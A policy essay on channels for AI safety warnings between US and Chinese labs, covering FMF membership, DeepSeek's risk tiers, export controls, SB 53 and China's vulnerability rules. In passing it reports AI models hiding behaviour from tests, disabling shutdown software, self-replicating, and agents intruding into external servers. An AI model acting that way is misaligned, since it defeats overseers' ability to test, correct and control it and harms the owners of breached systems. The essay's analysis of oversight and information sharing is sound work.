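The criteria in the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* do not require a company to be American. DeepSeek is a useful test case because it published a risk policy on December 3, 2026, which considerably strengthens its case for membership.

| What the FMF asks of a member | DeepSeek's record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to develop or deploy frontier models at scale | V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier | Pass |
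| Public acknowledgement of the risks, with guidelines for assessing and reducing them | New policy covers four systemic risks | Pass since December |
| Safety reviews throughout a model's life that can delay or suspend a release | A committee must approve riskier open releases | Pass on paper |
| Support for safety research, including outside evaluations and studies of social effects | Commissioned an outside test of V4 Pro | Partial |
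| Participation in the FMF's work, and funding for at least three years | No known offer | Unknown |

The Frontier Model Forum's capability requirement is easier to meet than it sounds. *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A model eight months behind the leaders should outperform those that have been out for a year, so DeepSeek meets the requirement with about four months to spare. The Forum also accepts ordinary benchmarks as evidence, and Chinese models do relatively well on those.

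The safety requirements used to be the main problem. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) describes DeepSeek's new policy, under which the company assesses the risk of cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, it compares a new model with existing ones and assigns a tier.

- L1 models are weaker than the best open-weight model. DeepSeek can release their weights once they pass the relevant safety tests.
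- L2 models match or beat the best open-weight model but remain below the closed frontier. They need further risk analysis and the approval of an internal ethics committee.
- L3 models match or beat the frontier. DeepSeek may release their weights only if it finds, and records internally, a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and its red line.

Before openly releasing any model, DeepSeek tests it without the filters that protect its online service, since those filters don't come with the weights. This partly answers the complaint that downloaded models lack the protections of hosted ones. DeepSeek's risk management policy also distinguishes what a model can do from what it is inclined to do. If the risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

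The tiers compare a model with its competitors, so a DeepSeek model could drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer if Moonshot released much stronger weights. The comparison also gives DeepSeek a practical reason to want American test results. DeepSeek has to know how good the closed American models are at hacking or biology to tell whether a model belongs in L3.

The committee may matter more than the tiers for anyone trying to send DeepSeek a warning. An American developer that wanted to report a fault would now know which body at the company could stop an open release. The committee has at least seven members, from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can call in outside experts. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* made the news easy to find in English the day after the policy came out.

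DeepSeek is a less promising source of warnings. It does not share its record of the safety margin, and neither Chinese report of the policy mentions a promise to tell other developers about a dangerous result or gives an example of a model the company has held back. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep safety promises that conflict with profit, and the same doubt applies to American companies.

Z.ai looked like the more natural partner two years earlier. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was the only Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories promised to identify dangerous capabilities that would cross a red line and to plan their response. But AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that no Chinese signatory had kept its Seoul promises,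 and that compliance among other signatories was patchy. DeepSeek did not sign at Seoul, yet its new policy contains much of what the signatories had promised.

Other Chinese companies that have tightened their safety rules may also become eligible. But even a company that met every written criterion would be applying to a board of its competitors.

### A channel that also guards against Chinese firms

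Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 6, 2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the FMF to detect distillation that breaks their terms of service. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part and pointed to a memo in which it had accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models. Google, Anthropic and the FMF declined to comment. The motive is partly commercial. A person familiar with US officials' estimates told Bloomberg that unauthorised distillation cost American labs billions of dollars in annual profit. The government made its own accusations in September.

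The FMF also has a safety argument. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, its director told Congress that distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards (Meserole, 2026). If the developer of the copy then releases the weights, criminals can use those abilities without any safeguards. This concern is reasonable, and it would be a safety problem even if American companies lost no money. But it means that the organisation best placed to warn Chinese developers also helps its members defend themselves against some of them.

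Members presumably detect distillation by comparing suspicious accounts and patterns of requests. If DeepSeek joined on the present terms and could see that material, it would learn which accounts they had spotted and how to hide new ones. DeepSeek might also worry about sharing its own findings, because a report describing a fault in its next model could reveal how it trained the model, and a competitor might use that as evidence of copying.

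The FMF could partly address this by discussing distillation in a separate channel closed to Chinese firms. That would protect the detection methods, but it wouldn't make DeepSeek's competitors any more willing to meet with it.

### The testing deal between OpenAI and Anthropic

Exchange is difficult even between American companies that already belong to the FMF. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had come close to an agreement to look for dangers in each other's models. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of the report, gives the proposed terms. The agreement would have been legally binding and would have excluded unreleased models. Each company would have tested the other's commercial models through an API, the interface that paying software developers use, and promised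 not to keep the other's data.

The deal's terms were modest. An American company can examine a downloaded DeepSeek model more thoroughly than OpenAI could have examined Claude under them. The tests would also have come too late to stop a model's first release, although they might have led to fixes afterwards.

The deal was abandoned after the companies' lawyers had reached the contract stage, and nobody has publicly explained why. Ehsan (2026), writing for investors in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, suggests two obstacles. A tester could use a model's answers for distillation, and if a company released a model despite a rival's written warning, the warning could be used against it in court. Elon Musk made a similar point about liability when he proposed cross-testing.

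Both explanations are plausible guesses, but the deal may have failed for a more ordinary reason. The legal risk would also apply to a warning from a Chinese company. If DeepSeek emailed an American company about a possible fault, the company's lawyers might prefer not to have received it, even if its engineers wanted to read it. The FMF's agreement shows that American companies can exchange jailbreaks and similar material once lawyers have settled the terms, but letting a rival search for new faults seems to be harder.

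### Who could receive a warning in China?

AIIA, an industry alliance, has the closest ties to developers. The industry ministry guides it, and CAICT, which belongs to that ministry, runs its secretariat. The first 17 signatories of AIIA's December 2024 safety commitments included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, MiniMax, Tencent and Z.ai. Moonshot, which develops Kimi, was not among them, so it would have missed a warning sent only to the first signatories.

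The commitments contain little about warning anyone. The companies promise to test models before release, prepare for security incidents and share safety research with the public. They also promise to "identify and report" flaws in their infrastructure, but don't specify who should receive the reports. The commitments include no promise to tell another developer about a dangerous model. The companies' public implementation reports are unlikely to reveal unpublished faults.

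AIIA's secretariat probably holds confidential findings. CAICT omits model names from most of its published test results, so it must know more than it has made public. AIIA can't compel companies to act, but they may have reason to follow its voluntary pledges, which could later become law. Singer points out that AIIA's recommendations and an industry pledge from 2019 and 2020 became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

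CnAISDA is better suited to talking to foreigners. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition whose main job is to represent China in international discussions. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, has been its main public spokesperson. Its founding document calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic risks.

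CnAISDA has no regulatory power over developers, and it did not test models itself when Singer and colleagues studied it. AI Frontiers found later in 2025 that the association had no dedicated staff or budget. Some members run tests, so they may hold confidential results, but CnAISDA has no evident right to collect them. An official from China's main economic planning agency has confirmed that the government backs the association, although their exact relationship is unclear. This backing would help CnAISDA get a message to Chinese officials, but it also makes the association less likely to be able to send a sensitive message abroad on its own initiative.

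The newest candidate is a pact on AI agents, which CAICT and a group of companies released on November 4, 2026, at an internet conference in Wuzhen. 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026) reports that the pact has 20 founding organisations, including Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, Baidu and Xiaomi, and carries out a government policy on strengthening industry self-discipline. Most of the pact's eight measures deal with ordinary commercial matters, such as making different companies' agents work together.

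In Science and Technology Daily, 崔 reports a much more relevant clause, under which the signatories will jointly build a mechanism for sharing risk information and coordinating responses, to guard against dangers that include agents getting out of control. In the Hugging Face case, such a mechanism might have let one company warn another while the agents were still passing notes. English-speaking readers could easily miss this clause, because *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) summarises the security measure as better protection against vulnerabilities and malicious exploits, and leaves out the sharing.

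The clause is still only a promise. The founders accept supervision by industry bodies and the public, but the reports don't mention foreign recipients or any penalty for a company that shares nothing. The 17 companies that 快科技 names do not include DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai or MiniMax.

| Organisation | Does it hold confidential findings? | Can it bind companies? | Could it tell foreigners without state approval? |
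|---|---|---|---|
| AIIA | Probably, through CAICT | No, but its pledges can lead to regulation | Unlikely, given the ministry's role |
| CnAISDA | Some members probably do | No | Unclear, and doubtful for sensitive results |
| Agent pact | It plans a sharing mechanism | Voluntary promises only | No sign that it could |

The last column is partly guesswork, since none of these organisations is known to have tried an exchange. But CAICT would very likely ask the ministry before sending OpenAI a confidential result about Alibaba. An American company writing to CAICT should also assume that the ministry could read the message.

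### Three ways to connect the two sides

Admitting a Chinese developer to the FMF would give that developer the most useful information, including the attacks and test details its engineers would need to reproduce a fault. The developer might not need full membership, since the FMF plans to try sharing with frontier companies outside its membership, though it hasn't named any. But the FMF warns in a brief that information sharing loses value quickly when participants fear competitive disadvantage or legal trouble. If OpenAI and Anthropic shared less because DeepSeek was included, all the companies could end up less informed than before. The arrangement would also reach only one of at least a dozen Chinese developers.

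A link between the FMF and a Chinese organisation could reach many more developers. Suppose the San Francisco lab told the FMF about its model's hidden behaviour and agreed to let it pass the warning on. The FMF could remove the company's name and anything that might help a competitor, then send the rest to CAICT, which could alert AIIA's members. CAICT is the obvious contact because it runs AIIA's secretariat, belongs to CnAISDA and helped found the agent pact.

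Linking the two bodies would require a new agreement, since the FMF's present one covers only its members, and American antitrust and export rules might limit what the FMF could send. Each warning would also pass through two more organisations, either of which could delay it or remove too much detail. The link would work best for findings that are safe for a government to read. For example, the ministry could misuse very little in a recommendation to check whether a model behaves differently when it detects no sign of testing, but it could misuse a new method for making a model write attack code.

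It might be easier to start with warnings from China. CAICT could send the FMF a fuller description of a fault than it publishes, still without naming the model. American developers would not need to know whether the fault came from Qwen or GLM to check their own systems for it.

Under the least ambitious arrangement, safety bodies would exchange only published test methods. Researchers already do this informally. AI Frontiers notes that Shanghai AI Lab used UK AISI's evaluation software for its own risk tests, and that the Fudan team mostly followed OpenAI's and Google's method for measuring self-replication. Companies from both countries also take part in open technical work on agents. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which promotes open standards for agents, announced in August that Alibaba had joined as a Gold Member. By October the foundation had 305 members, including the Chinese company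 Ant Group. Members do not have to disclose faults in unreleased models, which is probably one reason so many companies have joined.

If the San Francisco lab worked out how to expose the hidden behaviour, it could publish the test without revealing which model had failed or how it had trained that model. A developer in Hangzhou could then run the test on its own model without having to trust the American company's account. DeepSeek could use such tests because its policy already requires it to measure what its models are inclined to do.

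But a public test gets weaker as developers train on it and models learn to recognise it. Publishing some tests would also show attackers how to cause the harm those tests measure. Writing a good test can take weeks, so this arrangement could not have delivered an urgent warning about OpenAI's agents in July.

Published tests look like the best place to start because they need no confidential exchange and each side could use the other's. The FMF and CAICT could then add a private message telling developers which published test to run before their next release, without explaining why. The message would reveal very little, and it could save a Chinese or American lab several months of searching for a problem.

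## What do American rules allow a lab to tell a Chinese developer?

American law lets a lab publish almost any unclassified safety finding, which a Chinese developer can then read. Private warnings are harder, and the rules depend on who receives them. A lab could probably email DeepSeek a plain description of a fault without asking the government. The same email to Z.ai may need a licence, which officials would presume they should refuse. Antitrust law and company policy mostly discourage private warnings without forbidding them.

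The main rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which require a licence before certain goods, software and technical knowledge go to foreign countries or people. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, so an AI company's lawyers will read the rules cautiously. BIS does not appear to have published guidance on AI safety warnings, so lawyers have to do some guesswork about how the rules apply to such warnings.

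### When a warning counts as an export

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* counts sending something out of the United States "in any manner" as an export, so an email or phone call to Hangzhou can be an export if it contains "technology". The legal definition of technology, which DTSA's *Technology Definitions* reproduces, includes spoken communications and covers information necessary to develop, produce, use or repair an item, among other things.

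Suppose the San Francisco lab from the opening example writes, "Our new model behaves differently when it thinks nobody is testing it." That sentence is probably not technology, because nobody needs it to build anything. Another developer would most want to read an explanation of which training step caused the behaviour and how to change that step, but such an explanation comes much closer to the definition.

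Even then, the lab may not need a licence. According to the University of Washington's *General Technology Note*, which quotes the regulations, the specific controls apply to technology "required" for items on the Commerce Control List. The list includes advanced chips but has no entry for language models as such. Technology that isn't on the list usually falls into a leftover category called EAR99. A company can normally send EAR99 technology to China without a licence, unless the recipient or intended use is forbidden.

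If a lab shows technology or source code to a foreign citizen in the United States, the regulations also treat this as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". The rule goes by the most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer born in Shanghai who later became Canadian counts as Canadian. American citizens, permanent residents and people with certain protected statuses are exempt, as BIS's *Deemed Exports* explains. A lab can normally discuss a model's failure with a Chinese employee on a work visa, because the subject is not on the Control List, though unpublished chip designs may be on it. If the employee then describes the failure to a friend in Beijing, that is an ordinary export rather than a deemed one.

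### How publication changes the rules

The regulations do not cover information once it is available to the public without limits on passing it on. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* counts information as published if it is available on a public web page, in an open library or at a conference that the interested public can attend. The main exceptions are some encryption software and files for making guns. Z.ai can therefore read an American lab's paper on the day it comes out, even though the company is on a blacklist.

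Sending a manuscript privately also counts as publication if the lab intends to make the paper public and the recipients are foreign co-authors, journal reviewers, conference organisers or researchers doing fundamental research. So a lab could lawfully send a draft to a Tsinghua professor weeks before the paper appeared. Sending it to the DeepSeek committee that approves open releases would be harder to justify, because its members would be making a product decision.

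BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* sets out a separate exemption for fundamental research. It covers research in science, engineering and mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, provided the researchers have not accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication counts even if no journal accepts it.

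This exemption suits a university better than an AI company. Once a company decides to keep a result proprietary, the technology in it becomes subject to the regulations. The rules allow a patent review that only briefly delays publication, and a sponsor may check that a paper doesn't reveal the sponsor's confidential information. But if managers can suppress a paper because it would help a competitor, the researchers aren't free to publish, and the lab will struggle to claim the exemption before the managers decide whether to release the paper.

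As a result, an American lab can publish something that it could not lawfully tell Z.ai alone. This makes sense for most technical knowledge, because the government wants to stop American companies from privately helping particular organisations, and a public paper gives nobody special treatment. But it works badly for a new jailbreak, which a lab can't safely post online. The rules make it hardest to share such a finding in the safest way, which is to tell only the developers that need to fix it.

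A lab can avoid part of the problem by publishing a short notice about what to check and emailing the link to Chinese developers. If a Z.ai engineer replies to ask which settings the lab used, and the notice doesn't list them, the answer may be unpublished technology. The lab could add the settings to the public page and send the link again, which is clumsy but takes only a few minutes.

### Which Chinese developers are on the Entity List?

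The Entity List names foreign companies and other organisations that exporters need special licences to supply. If a listing covers "all items subject to the EAR", even EAR99 technology needs a licence, according to BIS's *Entity List*. The usual licence exceptions don't apply unless the listing allows them.

Z.ai has had this kind of listing since January 16, 2025, when it was still called Zhipu. The Federal Register (2025) notice names ten Zhipu companies, accuses them of advancing China's military modernisation through AI research, and sets a "presumption of denial" for licences. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury can add a company by majority vote, but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

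Zhang (2025) reports in *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact* that Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and that it already had all the core technology it needed. The company may be right about its ability to build models, but it could still miss warnings about their faults. MLex expected the listing to hurt international cooperation as well as business, in *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025). As the only Chinese signatory of the Seoul commitments, Zhipu would otherwise have been a natural company for American labs to contact.

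DeepSeek has come close to being listed. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a government panel approved adding it, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (Global Times, 2026), citing Reuters, dates the approval to 2025. An unpublished approval has no legal effect on American companies. But a lab that began exchanging findings with DeepSeek might have to stop immediately if the listing were published, and its lawyers may advise it not to start.

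In June 2026 the Pentagon put Alibaba on its list of "Chinese military companies", according to *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions* (Frontado, 2026). That list mainly affects Pentagon contracts and does not by itself require export licences. On November 24, the Commerce Department put an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore on the Entity List over suspected diversion of AI chips to China, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). The Entity List entry does not cover the Qwen team in Hangzhou, because a subsidiary's listing does not extend to its parent.

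In September 2025, BIS issued a rule that extended Entity List restrictions to firms at least half owned by a listed company. The government then suspended the rule, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until January 10, 2027. If the rule returns, a lab will need to check who owns a Chinese startup before sending it anything technical. Moonshot does not appear to be on the Entity List.

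### The control on model weights is gone

For a while the regulations covered AI models directly. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, the rule exempted open-weight models and closed models weaker than the best open ones.

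Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the rule, according to GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress. That month the head of BIS told enforcement staff not to apply it, as Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports. BIS sent a replacement to the White House in February 2026 and withdrew it two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). So the weights control remained in the regulations for about 18 months, but no one enforced it.

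A new rule ended the confusion on November 19, 2026, by formally rescinding most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule is interim, and BIS is taking public comments until January 19, 2027. A lab still can't privately send weights to Z.ai without a licence, because the Entity List covers weights like everything else.

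Chinese engineers might not need the weights to study a fault. BIS has long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export, provided they can't download it and don't receive code or controlled technology, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. On that reading, even Z.ai could query a faulty American model through a website. The November rule narrows this freedom by adding a licence requirement for chips going to data centres that provide Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 760 Nvidia H100s. Demonstrating one fault would need far less computing power than that.

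### Four findings and two recipients

The table compares DeepSeek, assuming it remains unlisted, with Z.ai. It assumes that the lab sends only unclassified material.

| Finding | Published | Sent privately to DeepSeek | Sent privately to Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public paper | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| An email describing a failure | No licence | Probably no licence | Licence if the email contains technology |
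| A test set for biological weapons knowledge | Depends on the answers, some of which may be too dangerous to post | Licence for some answers | Licence, very likely refused |
| A remedy with training code | No licence, except for some encryption software | Probably no licence | Licence, very likely refused |

The Control List covers technology for developing "intrusion software", but BIS exempts reports to people responsible for fixing a vulnerability. If the failure in the email is a security flaw, this exemption may let a lab explain a working attack to DeepSeek's security team. The exemption lifts only that control, so an email to Z.ai would still be subject to Entity List restrictions.

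This also makes it harder to improve foreign safety tests by sending the developer a few failed runs with the exact settings, as suggested earlier. An American non-profit that found a fault in GLM-5.3 might need a licence to tell Z.ai privately how to reproduce it, even though Z.ai built the model. The non-profit probably wouldn't need a licence to send DeepSeek similar information about DeepSeek V4 Pro.

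The biological test set is the hardest case, because the correct answers could be more sensitive than the questions. Many answers would come from textbooks and published papers, which anyone may share. But an expert might write down an unpublished technique for growing a dangerous pathogen, and the Control List includes technology for producing certain pathogens and toxins. The State Department has its own, stricter rules for weapons data. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI filtered out sensitive material before releasing WMDP, a public test of weapons knowledge, in 2024. A lab could do the same, or tell a Chinese developer which dangerous skills to test and let the developer write its own questions.

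Training code is simpler because the lab can post it on a public site. The lab's main objection would probably be commercial.

### Exemptions that BIS could copy

BIS already lets American companies tell Huawei about some security vulnerabilities in its existing networks and equipment. It put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and granted this lasting exemption in 2020. Officials presumably realised that flaws in Huawei's equipment could hurt its customers, including some in America. Z.ai is also on the list but has no such exemption, even though American companies run its GLM models. BIS could add one for warnings about dangerous model behaviour without allowing Z.ai to buy chips.

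BIS also lets American companies share some technology with listed firms while they work together on a technical standard they intend to publish. If a standards group took up tests for AI agents, engineers from OpenAI and Z.ai could discuss unpublished details there, provided the technology wasn't in the more sensitive parts of the Control List. Standards work would be too slow for an urgent warning, but it could help with the published tests that the two countries' industry bodies might exchange.

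### When the government helped with the test

A lab can't avoid classification rules by publishing. An executive order lets officials classify information that the government owns, produces or controls if its release could damage national security, including information about weapons of mass destruction. Officials usually can't classify a company's own results. But if government experts use classified knowledge to test a model, the resulting score or transcript may be classified. If so, even staff at the company that built the model can't see it without the right clearance.

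The Atomic Energy Act sets a stricter rule for nuclear weapons. It restricts information on their design and production whether or not the government created it. If a model worked out a useful design detail by itself, the developer might not legally be able to show it to most of its own employees.

The remedy may be easier to share. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, on a filter that detects dangerous questions about them. Officials drew up a list of warning signs that was not too secret for Anthropic's engineers to use. In 2025 the company said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum. A Chinese developer could learn from a public description of such a filter without seeing the classified knowledge behind it.

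### What lawyers and companies discourage

Antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Describing a jailbreak to a rival is unlikely to violate that ban. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns, and the same reasoning applies to many AI findings. The risk grows if companies discuss prices or agree to delay their products. OpenAI could tell Alibaba why it was delaying a model and let Alibaba decide for itself how to respond. The two companies would need legal advice before promising each other to wait until March.

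Company policy can be stricter than the law. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies from using its services, wherever they operate, if they are more than half owned by firms from unsupported countries, including China. OpenAI doesn't offer its services in China either. These policies don't stop an Anthropic employee from warning Moonshot about a fault, but Moonshot would have no approved way to test it on Claude, even where BIS would allow remote access.

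Employees have less freedom to share findings than their employers do. An engineer who passes an unpublished finding to a friend in China without the company's permission may be breaking a confidentiality agreement, and risks prosecution for stealing trade secrets even if the export rules require no licence. The company can remove both risks by authorising the message.

To warn DeepSeek privately, the San Francisco lab mostly needs approval from its own lawyers and managers. They have reasons to say no, since the lab could gain little from the email and could face years of questions from Congress about it. A technical warning to Z.ai is different because the law may prohibit it.

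### What labs must tell the authorities

Labs share information with government officials under several American laws and agreements. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the most important of these for frontier developers.

| Duty or agreement | Who receives the information | Deadline | Can it reach China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 incident reports | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | Only through anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 |
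| SB 53 transparency reports | The public | At or before a model's release | Yes |
| Securities rules on cyber incidents | The public, if the company is listed on a stock exchange | Four business days after deciding that the incident is material | Yes |
| Testing agreements with CAISI | CAISI | As agreed | Only as the agreement and secrecy laws allow |

SB 53 requires a developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in 2027, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

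SB 53's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Three of its four categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but excludes deception in a test designed to bring it out. The San Francisco lab might therefore not have to report the hidden behaviour if it found it in such a test, but might have to if the model showed it during ordinary work. OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal injured nobody, so it is doubtful that the law required a report.

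California exempts individual reports from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after considering trade secrets and national security. The law does not list foreign governments or companies as recipients. The annual summaries will be public, but a Chinese developer could read about a failure many months after it happened and would not learn which model had failed.

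CAISI's first voluntary agreements, signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, gave the government access to major new models before and after release. Federal employees commit a crime if they disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority, so CAISI would need the company's consent or another legal basis to send a confidential test result to Beijing. It would also have to remove anything classified.

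None of these reporting duties forbids a lab from issuing its own warning. A lab that reports an incident to California can publish a notice the same day and email the link to DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and even Z.ai.

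## What do Chinese rules allow a lab to tell outsiders?

Chinese law leaves labs fairly free to publish findings about how their models behave, and Chinese labs have published several alarming ones. The rules are much stricter about security flaws. A company has two days to report a flaw in its own product to the government, and researchers may not privately describe an undisclosed flaw to most foreigners. It is unclear whether a model's dangerous behaviour counts as such a flaw. China once punished a company that told an American foundation about a flaw before telling the government, so a cautious lab may withhold findings it could legally share.

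### The Log4j case

Log4j is a free program that records what other software does, and developers have built it into thousands of products. In November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, found that an attacker could take over a server by getting Log4j to record a certain line of text. A chat message on a Minecraft server could be enough (Scott, Bracket and colleagues, *Dragon Tails*, 2022). Chen emailed the location of the faulty code and a working demonstration to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that supports Log4j. Most of the dates below come from an official American investigation, the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022).

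| Date (2021) | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1 | China's new vulnerability rules take effect |
| November 24 | Chen reports the flaw to Apache |
| December 9 | A Chinese security company posts about the flaw on WeChat, and Chen alerts Apache |
| December 10 | Apache releases a fix |
| December 13 | Alibaba tells the industry ministry, according to the Chinese government |
| December 22 | Chinese media report that the ministry has suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud |

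The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which also guides AIIA and oversees CAICT, had already heard about the Log4j flaw from someone else. ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability* says the ministry received that report on December 9. Reuters' *China regulator suspends cyber security deal with Alibaba Cloud* (2021) says the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from a partnership for sharing information about cyber threats and planned to reconsider after six months.

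The penalty was mild, with no reported fine. But Alibaba's engineer had followed normal practice among security researchers by telling the people who could fix the flaw. Alibaba made this point itself and said it had not at first realised how serious the flaw was, Caixin Global (2021) reported. It also promised to improve its compliance. If Alibaba had told MIIT within two days, the ministry would have known about the flaw, one of the worst software flaws in years, two weeks before Apache released the fix.

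It is still unclear which rule Alibaba broke, if any. The ministry published no statement about its decision, and the Chinese government did not answer the Cyber Safety Review Board's question about a sanction. An anonymous source told Scott and colleagues that the ministry had more likely relied on the partnership's contract than on the new rules.

### The 2021 vulnerability rules

Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, still list the 2021 rules among China's main cybersecurity regulations. Four provisions matter most to an AI lab.

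- A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must send MIIT the details within two days.
- The rules "encourage" anyone who finds a flaw in another company's product to tell that company and the government.
- Researchers may not publish a flaw before the product's maker has a fix, unless they go through the maker, MIIT and the police ministry.
- Researchers may not give an undisclosed flaw to people or organisations abroad, except the product's maker.

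Log4j was not Alibaba's product, so on a plain reading the rules only encouraged Alibaba to report the flaw. Shen makes this point in *Apache Log4j bug*, published in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. MIIT could reply that Alibaba had presumably built Log4j into its own cloud services, which made the flaw Alibaba's too. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, think that researchers seem to have a duty to report flaws in other companies' software, but they base this on news coverage of Alibaba's suspension. Because they saw Alibaba suspended, companies may act as if they must report such flaws, even though the written rules don't clearly require it.

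The limit on telling foreigners did not apply to Chen's email, since Apache maintained the product. Schneier (2021), in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits*, argued that the rules only block the trade in cyberweapons and leave researchers free to warn a product's maker abroad. That is true of a flaw in one product, but AI models often share weaknesses. Suppose a lab in Hangzhou finds a new jailbreak for its own model and suspects it also works on Claude. Anthropic didn't make the Hangzhou model, so if a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability, the rules bar the lab from describing it to Anthropic. If the lab tries the jailbreak on Claude and it works, Anthropic is the maker of a flawed product, and the lab may warn it. But Anthropic bars Chinese-owned companies from using Claude, so the lab would have trouble running that test.

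### How would the law classify a dangerous behaviour?

Suppose the lab in the opening example, whose model hides a dangerous behaviour from tests, is the one in Hangzhou. Its lawyers would have to consider four legal categories.

| Category | Does the hidden behaviour fit? | Who has to be involved? | May the lab tell an American developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Doubtful | MIIT, within two days | Not privately, unless the developer's own product has the flaw |
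| Cybersecurity incident | Only if it causes harm | Usually the internet regulator, within four hours | No separate ban |
| Important data | Only if officials have identified it as such | The internet regulator, before the data leaves China | Yes, after a security assessment |
| State secret | Only if officials have designated it | Secrecy authorities | Not without official approval |

The vulnerability rules cover "network products". The law firm Linklaters defines these to include software that collects, stores and processes information as part of a network, so an online chatbot probably qualifies. It is less clear whether a behaviour that a model learned in training counts as a vulnerability. The company has to report the product's version and the flaw's technical characteristics and then organise a repair, which suits a coding error better. An attack that makes an AI agent follow instructions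 in a stranger's email is much closer to an ordinary security flaw.

Chinese researchers don't seem to treat most faults in models as vulnerabilities. Fangcun published how often DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash disabled its shutdown software, and Fudan published its self-replication results for Alibaba's Qwen. Neither group is known to have waited for a fix or to have got into trouble with MIIT.

A separate set of measures, in force since November 1, 2025, covers incidents. According to DLA Piper (2025), an incident is an event that harms networks, information systems or their data and has negative effects on the nation, society or economy. The cause can be a software defect, so the measures could cover an AI agent that breaks into another company's servers. They would not cover the hidden behaviour as long as it had appeared only in tests.

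The measures require foreign and Chinese network operators in China to report only incidents that are at least "relatively large", such as a leak of more than a million people's personal information, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025). Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report and most others have four, according to ABI Research's *November Deadline Approaches for Chinese Network Operators' New Cyber Incident Responsibilities* (2025). California allows 15 days for most AI incidents. OpenAI needed about a day to connect its alarm with the Hugging Face intrusion, so a Chinese lab in the same position might have to file a report before it understood what its agents had done.

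The definition does not make clear whether harm abroad counts. If a Chinese agent broke into an Australian health portal and damaged nothing in China, the developer might reasonably conclude it had nothing to report. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) notes that the measures add detail to duties in older laws but create no new substantive ones.

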